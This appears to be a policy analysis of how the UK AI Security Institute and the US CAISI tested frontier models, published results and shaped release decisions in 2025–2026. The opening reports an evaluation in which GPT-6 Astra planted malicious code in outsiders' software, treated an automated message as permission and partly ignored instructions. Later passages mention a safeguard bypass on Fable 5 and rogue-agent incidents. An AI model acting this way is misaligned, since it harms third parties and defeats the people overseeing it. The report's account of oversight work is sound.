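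Some of the flaws the institutes find are much harder to fix than a weak filter. For example, a developer cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Bad behaviour by the model itself may be the hardest problem to fix. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, September 2026) reported on simulations that resembled the July incident. GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in outsiders' software more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It often asked for permission and then treated an automated message as approval. More explicit instructions not to use the internet reduced the attacks but did not stop them. The model may sometimes have recognised that it was in a simulation, but the researchers did not think this removed the concern. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra about a month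 after UK AISI publicly described the July incident.

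## How the institutes' remits changed when they were renamed

The British government took the word "safety" out of its institute's name in February 2025, and the American government did the same in June. Neither government closed its institute, but an institute can stay open and still lose its purpose, so what the staff worked on before and after matters more than the names. UK AISI studied sabotage and rogue agents after it was renamed.

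### What Britain dropped and added

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explained the change by saying that the institute studied serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also argued, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, that businesses will use AI only if they can trust it, and that work on security would therefore help the technology spread.

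He removed bias and freedom of speech from the remit. He told the conference that the institute's staff were scientists and should not be deciding what counted as discrimination.

The main addition was crime, with a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on problems including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Reports of such material had quadrupled in a year, according to figures Kyle cited from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes it. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory to assess scientific abilities that have both peaceful and military uses. Kyle, who had mentioned the sudden success of the Chinese company DeepSeek earlier in the speech, also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

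Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he said in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name fitted the priorities the team had "always" had.

That was mostly true, but "always" was an overstatement. Meyer (2025) points out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had also looked at whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services. Sunak's government had given it those tasks, and the institute had invited researchers to apply for grants to study these questions.

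### How people read the change after Paris

The announcement came days after an AI summit in Paris, where Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Meyer saw the new name as part of a British strategy of following President Trump.

That reading is plausible. Britain's science minister had no obvious domestic reason to announce that a team known for testing AI for biological and hacking risks would leave free speech alone, whereas American Republicans often complained that AI safety was a cover for censorship. But ministers never gave this as their reason, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start.

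Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was more worried about the subjects dropped from the remit. He told Meyer that the government no longer seemed to see bias and discrimination as a priority, and that it was unclear who would now deal with harms it had promised to tackle through the institute.

The government had not answered Meyer's question about who would do this. Kyle (2025) gave an answer on 24 February in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that other parts of his department were handling bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and through work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. But paying people to develop remedies is different from checking new frontier models for bias, and his letter did not identify who would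 do the checking.

On the same day, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. It planned to draw on the company's Economic Index, which uses anonymised conversations with Claude to study how people use AI at work. The government mentioned no money, and ministers wanted similar deals with other developers. The Sovereign AI unit, a separate body from the institute, negotiated the agreement, but the government was now hoping for economic help from a company whose models its own institute tested. That gave it a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. There is no clear sign that this softened the tests, and UK AISI's 2026 report on Anthropic's filters was unflattering.

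### Whether "security" replaced "safety" in substance

Loss of control is the best subject for checking how the remits changed, because a government that cared only about criminals and hostile states would have little use for research on it.

Meyer wrote that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI running amok. The press release partly supported this reading, because it discussed only what people might do with AI. However, Kyle said in Munich that the staff wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". He repeated the warning in his letter to Onwurah, writing that some risks might come "from the models themselves".

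The institute's later work supports Kyle's account. By autumn 2025 it had appointed a head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. That December it published its self-replication results. In 2026 it tested whether models would sabotage safety research and investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked real people's software. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed alignment and control among the solutions it was working on.

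The UK institute's description of itself has changed little. Michelle Donelan called it the first state-backed organisation focused on "advanced AI safety for the public interest", according to SC Media UK. The institute now says it was the first such organisation dedicated to making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial".

Some research on society also continued. The persuasion study in Science and the experiments on chatbots and voters both concern public opinion, one of the subjects Meyer thought the institute had given up. The studies may have begun before the renaming, but the institute chose to finish and publish them. The British institute therefore lost little besides its work on bias when it was renamed.

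### What Washington changed in June 2025

The American institute was already narrower than its name suggested. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists the three goals the Commerce Department gave it in May 2024: to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support the institutions and communities working on the subject. A month later, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly (2024), presented a plan to test frontier models directly, starting with abilities that could threaten national security. She also argued that safety creates trust, trust leads people to adopt AI, and adoption speeds up innovation. Kyle made much the same argument in Munich.

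The institute continued under its old name for more than four months after Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. On 3 June, Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Lutnick's explanation was much more hostile to the old institute than Kyle's had been. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", and then promised that the centre would keep commercial systems secure to national security standards. Paulo Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, called the language somewhat contradictory and judged that the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation.

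The duties announced with the statement changed less than Lutnick's words suggested. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for hacking and weapons risks. It would also keep working with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

Most of the new duties concerned trade and foreign rivals. The centre became industry's main contact in the federal government. It would compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system). It would also help secure American "dominance" of international AI standards. The list omitted algorithmic discrimination and labels for AI-made material, two subjects on which Vice President Harris had expected the original institute to write guidance.

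Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the new remit as paying more attention to the potential of commercial AI while continuing to test for safety and vulnerabilities. Some supporters of the old institute were relieved. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan and industry support.

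### What the AI Action Plan added

Seven weeks later, the White House gave the centre more to do in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan is mainly about building AI faster and selling it abroad, but it put the centre in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported that the plan also called on the centre to help the teams that respond to cyberattacks prepare for incidents involving AI, and told NIST and other agencies to prioritise recruiting AI researchers.

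The White House's AI Action Plan reassured people who had feared that the US institute would be closed. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) listed the section on testing first among the plan's promising recommendations, but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Bullock works at the Institute for Law and AI, a research group that had no stake in praising the administration.

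The plan even included research close to the old idea of AI safety. It proposed that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military technology, work with the centre on how AI models reach their outputs and how to keep the models under control.

The plan also made political speech part of the centre's work, with a request that it study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and censored their answers. There are good reasons to study this. But Kyle had said that government scientists should stay out of freedom of speech altogether, while the US government objected to such work only when it concerned American models.

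### The work before and after

The duties and the published work of both institutes suggest the following changes.

| Line of work | UK AISI since February 2025 | The American centre since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons and hacking | Continued, with closer links to defence | Continued |
| Safeguards | Continued | Continued |
| Loss of control | Continued and probably grew | Not among its listed duties, but the subject of guidance in 2026 |
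| Bias and discrimination | Dropped | Not among its listed duties |
| Political influence | Continued, mainly as research on persuasion | Foreign models only |
| Crime such as fraud and child abuse | New team | Not among its listed duties |
| Foreign models | New instruction to test them | Grew into most of its published testing |
| Commercial adoption and standards | Little | Grew |

At the US centre, the testing and the staff who do it have changed the least. Transformer reported in July 2026, citing two people familiar with the centre, that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden. Its staff still included a head of AI safety. The May 2026 agreements allowed tests in classified settings, although Lutnick's list had put the centre in charge only of unclassified tests.

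Joint tests with the British also continued, but the published ones covered two American models in 2024 and a Chinese one in 2026. Work on AI agents grew; the old institute had studied how attackers could hijack agents, and the centre later tested Chinese models for that weakness. The centre also started an initiative on standards for agents, which NIST says should let people adopt agents with confidence and let different agents work together.

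Commercial aims became much more prominent. In slides from a March 2026 meeting, NIST (2026) gave the centre five areas of focus. Two were about getting people to use AI, at home and abroad, and the others were competing with China, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. The slide did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. In Kelly's plan, wider use had been the reward for making AI safe, but the slide listed it first. Under the Action Plan, NIST's AI Consortium was to help develop new ways of measuring AI, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. The consortium now focuses on innovation and adoption too, although its six task groups all work on measurement and evaluation.

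The centre returned to loss of control in October 2026, 16 months after Lutnick had left it off the list of priorities. Following a summer in which AI agents had broken into real systems, the centre issued joint advice on such incidents with the cyber defence agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026). *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices, from preparing for an incident to reporting it. The advice covers how to deal with a rogue agent, not why agents go rogue, so it is narrower than the British work.

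By then the centre had its third name. The name followed from a change of wording that Trump ordered in September because he thought the technology had a branding problem, according to *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Morales, 2026). The centre's new list of duties repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### Which forecasts of closure failed

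Adam Aft wrongly predicted that Trump would quickly eliminate the institute. Trump revoked the order, but the testing continued. Fears in February 2025 that layoffs would gut the institute were also too pessimistic.

Cousineau guessed correctly, though without much confidence, that Trump would reorganise the institute instead of closing it. Dean Ball's prediction was better still. He had expected Republicans to allow focused work on major risks, and the testing half of Lutnick's list is that kind of work.

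The sceptics were partly right about the remits. The institutes in both countries dropped their work on discrimination, and Birtwistle's complaint still applies. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted governments to test how AI products affect the people who use them, but both institutes have concentrated on how the most capable models could be misused.

Giving up those subjects may have helped the American institute survive and keep its testers. Republicans who attacked AI safety as censorship objected much less to tests for biological weapons, and several Republican senators had defended the agency.

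The American centre's remit is less secure than UK AISI's, although a minister could rewrite either. UK AISI was renamed with a promise that its work would stay the same, and it mostly did. The American centre's duties were set by a commerce secretary who had denounced the standards it inherited, and Congress has not written those duties into law. Transformer concluded in July 2026 that nobody was threatening to close the centre but that the administration had sidelined it.

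## What the public learns from government tests

After testing a model, an institute can publish a full report, give the developer a summary for its system card, add the results to a wider report that names no models, or publish nothing. British testers have done all four, and in 2026 they published much more about named models. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reports.

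### What each kind of publication tells outsiders

A full report is the most useful kind of publication. For example, CAISI published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 that describes its methods in enough detail for another laboratory to attempt the same tests.

A system card usually has room for only a few paragraphs on an outside test, and the developer decides whether to include them. Anthropic published UK AISI's unflattering findings in June 2026, but another company could leave out a bad result, and readers might never know the test took place.

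A report that combines test results without naming the models can show how quickly AI is improving across the industry. UK AISI's December 2025 report did this well, but a hospital choosing between two chatbots could not use it to find out which had weaker safeguards.

### How British practice changed

UK AISI became more open about its test results during 2024, then less open. In May 2024 it published results without naming the models. That autumn, its joint reports with US AISI named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI then went back to sharing most results only with developers and other officials, and its December 2025 report named no models.

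In 2026 UK AISI began to name models regularly. It published hacking results for Claude Mythos Preview within a week of Anthropic announcing the model in April, and for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December. When models attacked outsiders during its July test, the institute named them a week after its staff discovered the problem. That report embarrassed the institute as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose cooperation it needs. But it would have been hard to stay silent, because part of the attack took place in public on GitHub.

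Outsiders still cannot tell which models the institute has tested. The public learned from the Financial Times, not from the institute, that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1. A published list of tested models and test dates would give outsiders this information without revealing anything dangerous.

### Why testers keep results private

Developers give the institutes access to unreleased models voluntarily. If an institute disclosed a flaw before the developer had fixed it, or described a product that rivals had not yet seen, the developer might refuse to share its next model. This gives developers some influence over what the institutes publish, even if they never ask for a change.

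Some details are also dangerous to publish. Anyone could copy a working method for getting past a chatbot's filters, and a full record of a simulated attack could help a real attacker. Test questions have to stay private, or a developer could train its next model on them.

These are good reasons to withhold some things temporarily. An institute can keep a jailbreak secret until the developer has blocked it, and its test questions secret for as long as it uses them. Neither reason justifies permanently hiding whether a model sold to the public gave dangerous help.

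The need to keep developers' trust probably explains what the institutes publish better than the danger of publishing does. CAISI has published most freely about open-weight models, which it can test without anyone's permission. It has done so although flaws in these models are the hardest to repair, and it even reported that GLM-5.2 would help to build cyberattacks.

### What Washington published before the halt

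The American institute's main public assessments of named models show a clear change after its first year.

| Model tested | Developer's country | Report published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), with UK AISI | United States | November 2024 |
| OpenAI o1, with UK AISI | United States | December 2024 |
| Three DeepSeek models | China | September 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | After tests in November 2025 |
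| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 17 July 2026 |
| Kimi K3, with UK AISI | China | 23 July 2026 |

The reports on Chinese models could be useful to businesses. For example, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* described Moonshot AI's model as the most capable from China when it came out. Some of these reports included American models, mainly for comparison.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May 2026, but the public could read only a handful. To learn what it had found in a new American model, people usually had to rely on the developer, as when OpenAI described the weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. The halt in June therefore ended a practice that had already become narrow.

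### The deleted page and the order to stop

Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had removed the announcement of CAISI's three new testing agreements from its website. The link led first to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. The press had already covered the agreements, so the deletion hid little, but it removed the official record of what the companies had agreed to.

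The instruction to pause publication mattered more. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. The pause would last while the government carried out Trump's executive order on AI and cybersecurity, signed a week earlier. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, the officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

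Security was probably not the only motive. Some officials told the Journal that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the newspaper called the order a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The order also let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A standards agency that routinely publishes its work was losing influence over test results to an intelligence agency that normally keeps its work secret.

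### Senator Budd's objection

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director. His office published the letter four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Budd (2026) accepted much of the administration's case. He praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that hostile states might steal American technology or attack systems that depend on it. But he argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests, and that companies need to know about the security flaws CAISI found in DeepSeek's models so they can avoid unsafe products. He asked the White House to let CAISI and the NSA work together and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

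That wording makes it easy for officials to refuse. Budd's examples are also all Chinese models, so the White House could address his most specific concern without publishing anything about an American model.

### Whether publication has resumed

CAISI did publish again that summer. It finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released the assessment nine days later, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The release came 38 days after the Journal's story. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and CAISI updated it on 12 August.

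The Kimi report disclosed less about American models than the GLM-5.2 report, in which CAISI had named them and given their scores. The text of the Kimi report says that "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 17 for Kimi K3, but does not name those models.

The new reports also left out propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a politically awkward subject. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was to publish its findings on both "as appropriate", and its September 2025 report on DeepSeek covered censorship. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings. CAISI's summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment lists none, and the Kimi K3 report covers only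 hacking. Khanna (2026) also asked Lutnick to explain, by 1 September, the deleted page and the blocked reports.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That claim is too broad, because it leaves out the July reports and the centre's continuing work on methods. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. In October Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a chemistry test through a partnership with the centre. Government agencies can use the test to judge the risk from a model, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The centre's draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards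 Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The Associated Press seems to have been right about results on named models. As of 5 December, the latest model assessment on NIST's list of announcements was that of Kimi K3. In late November the centre's own page still featured GLM-5.2 as news. Both records are incomplete, since the list omits GLM-5.2 and the page omits Kimi K3. A later report could therefore be missing from both, though nobody appears to have cited one.

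The centre resumed publishing test results in July, for two Chinese models, and then stopped again. It still publishes advice on how to test models, but not its findings on new American ones. The original reason for the pause has also weakened, because the White House announced in August that it had finished a framework for testing models, one of the main tasks set by the executive order.

### The testing framework that nobody could read

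The White House announced on 3 August that its AI testing framework was final. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework is voluntary and concerns the hacking abilities of advanced American models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not publish the framework, the measurements testers would use, or the date companies would start using it.

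More than five weeks later, on 10 September, the White House still had not released its framework for testing AI models (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. The government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, welcomed the quick response but said the pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

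The two sides reached an agreement about the request in September. But Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

If the government published its testing rules but kept the scores private, outsiders could still judge whether the tests were sensible and whether officials treated companies alike. With both hidden, a developer could truthfully announce that its model had gone through government testing, and customers would not know what that meant.

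### How strong the case for secrecy is

The security case for secrecy is strongest for the content of the tests. If officials revealed exactly which hacking tasks make a model dangerous enough for extra checks, a developer could train its model to score just below the limit. An enemy could also learn which weaknesses in American systems worry the government most. Car crash tests, which the Associated Press used as a comparison, do not have this problem because knowing how a car crumples does not help anyone attack it.

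The case for secrecy is much weaker for overall scores. Criminals could use a high hacking score to choose a model, and a foreign spy agency could use it to decide which one to steal, but developers publish impressive scores themselves. UK AISI reported the two Astra models' success on its hardest simulated network without publishing instructions for an attack. American officials could do the same, or wait until the developer had fixed a flaw before describing it.

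The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that people should not have to accept what AI systems produce purely on trust in institutions. It had complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that claims about AI safety rely entirely on tests by the companies or by testers they choose. UK AISI publishes its own results, so "entirely" is too strong, but the complaint is close to the truth for an American who wants to know what the US government has found.

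Publication also lets outsiders check the testers. On the same set of browser-hacking tasks, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21% in its assessment of that model and 24% in its Kimi K3 report. Different settings may explain the gap, which does not change the conclusion that Kimi K3 was better. Because both reports are public, researchers can see the difference and ask about it.

Private businesses lose the most from the halt. Federal agencies may still benefit from unpublished tests, because CAISI helps the government evaluate AI before buying it, but banks and hospitals do not get that help. Members of Congress can ask for private briefings, but Khanna had to write to Lutnick to find out why reports had disappeared. Other members are deciding whether to give the centre more money without being able to show voters much of its recent work.

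Secrecy can also make it impossible to judge the government's decisions. In June officials forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline, days after the centre seems to have tested the model. The Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar told PBS in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that officials feared users could get past the model's safeguards, but that few details were known. Without the test results, neither Anthropic's customers nor its critics could tell whether the government had overreacted.

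## Who decides whether a model is released in the United States

In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back another. People who had expected governments to control model releases were right about the United States, at least that summer. CAISI tested models in both cases, but Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and a changing group of White House officials made the decisions. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, has since gained a larger role than either CAISI or the White House's cyber office, the ONCD.

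### The contest over who should test

The argument began in spring 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, security officials wanted intelligence agencies, rather than civilian standards bodies, to evaluate such models before release. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, proposed a new testing centre in the office of the director of national intelligence, who oversees those agencies.

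The proposal was reasonable because intelligence agencies know how foreign hackers work and are used to keeping secrets. But Lawfare, a site about national security law, pointed out that CAISI had a head start in building the expertise and equipment for testing models. Some of Silicon Valley's allies in the administration opposed the planned executive order altogether because they thought it would repeat Biden's approach.

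Trump rejected a draft executive order in May. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version allowed 30 days and added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March, reportedly helped persuade Trump to wait and dropped his opposition once the period was shorter. The 30-day limit seems to have come from bargaining rather than an estimate of how long good tests take.

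### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

The secret benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking. A model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability counts, so the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

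| Body | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| NSA director | Decides which models are covered |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Develop the benchmark and design the framework |
| National cyber director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the benchmark, the framework and which models are covered |
| Commerce Department, through NIST's director | Advises on the benchmark and the framework |
| Developers | Choose whether to take part |

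The order does not name CAISI. The centre can contribute through NIST's director, but the NSA director does not have to consult the Commerce Department before deciding that a model is covered.

If a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 September and to the public some weeks later, it could give the government access under the framework from 2 August. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to these "trusted partners", so the government may see the model well over a month before the public does. The developer and the government choose the partners together, and the partners get early access so they can find and repair weaknesses in important systems.

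The maximum is thirty days, and a developer can offer less time or none. This part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for new models. But the order does not forbid officials from using other laws to restrict a model, and a later clause preserves departments' existing legal powers. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the arrangement voluntary in form but noted how much government machinery it created.

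The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out or the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order provided no new money. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA director would both help set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposed that independent, federally funded research centres assess the standards, while government agencies kept the final decision. That would be a useful safeguard, since a developer can't easily challenge a secret test.

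### How the government took Fable 5 offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different legal power against Anthropic.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic did not say which US agency took part, but it was probably CAISI.

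Researchers at Amazon found a prompt that got past some of those safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon's concerns reached the government through Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, although he does not directly oversee AI testing.

At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they used the models, so it switched both off for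 everyone.

The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials regularly send such letters about computer chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but a ban covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

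This power seems poorly suited to Amazon's finding, because identifying software flaws is very different from building a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and Lutnick withdrew it after 18 days, so apparently no court considered the legal argument. In practice the power was very strong, because a ban on foreign users also takes the product away from Americans if the seller cannot tell them apart.

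Lutnick signed the letter, but accounts differ on how much he decided. Transformer described a struggle for influence among Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders, with Lutnick apparently less important. Axios described him as newly powerful because of the dispute. According to Transformer, Politico listed seven officials who weighed in on the response to Mythos, none of them from CAISI. Chris Fall, then head of CAISI, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following week.

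CAISI could have done a good job of determining whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. Anthropic compared the model with others itself and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and officials may have had other evidence. But if the comparison is right, the government withdrew a product over something that competitors' products could already do.

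The government eased the ban in two stages. On 26 June it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Lutnick wrote that the talks had produced "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

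Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have reached that view only after the shutdown, so its agreement doesn't show that it disagreed with the shutdown. UK AISI had got single questions past the original filters within hours, so "extraordinarily strong" doesn't mean unbreakable.

CAISI's favourable results probably helped Anthropic's case for bringing the models back, but there is no evidence that they decided the outcome. Lutnick's letter instead cited an evaluation by another part of his department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5* reported that the bureau had assessed "diversion risks", the chance that the technology would reach the wrong people. Anthropic had also promised,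 among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them, according to the German broadcaster DW. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again.

Some people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the ban on Fable 5. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop contract terms against using Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal judge found the label unconstitutional. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the administration's allies denied any connection between the dispute and the ban.

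### Why OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6

The administration's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later suggests that a grudge was not the only reason. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

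Lutnick had spoken to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the day before. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Sources quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* described the call as a warning not to release the model without agencies' approval. The Axios source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" abilities.

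OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman had told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer", starting with 20 partners. In a milder public statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

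No account mentions a legal order, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just seen the Commerce Department use a private letter to remove a competitor's product from the market. The company might reasonably have treated a request from the same commerce secretary as an instruction.

CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions. On 7 July a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given the company the "green light". OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman had expected a delay of about that length.

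CAISI mattered more here than in the shutdown of Fable 5, because the public launch waited while its staff tested the model. Transformer still describes the centre as peripheral to both the delay and the approval. Both can be true if CAISI did the testing and other officials decided what to do with the results. There is no public evidence that CAISI found a flaw OpenAI had to fix, so the government may have delayed the release without changing the model.

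### Gold Eagle and the choice of partners

When a developer releases a model in stages, the developer's first partners may be the only outsiders who can use it for weeks or months. Until July 2026, developers chose those partners. Anthropic gave organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak.

On 17 July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the administration was now dictating who could use the companies' new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a programme called Gold Eagle, under which the government had to approve both companies' partner lists. Quartz (2026), which also relied on CNBC, describes a central body whose approval companies would need before adding partners to a launch. These accounts leave it unclear how much of the programme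 was already operating.

The White House said that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. The closest legal basis for a government veto is the clause in the June order that lets developers and the government collaborate on choosing trusted partners, though it does not grant one. In July, officials had not finished the framework that the clause belonged to. Commerce could probably block foreign partners with export controls, but it had no obvious legal way to stop Anthropic from giving a model to an American hospital.

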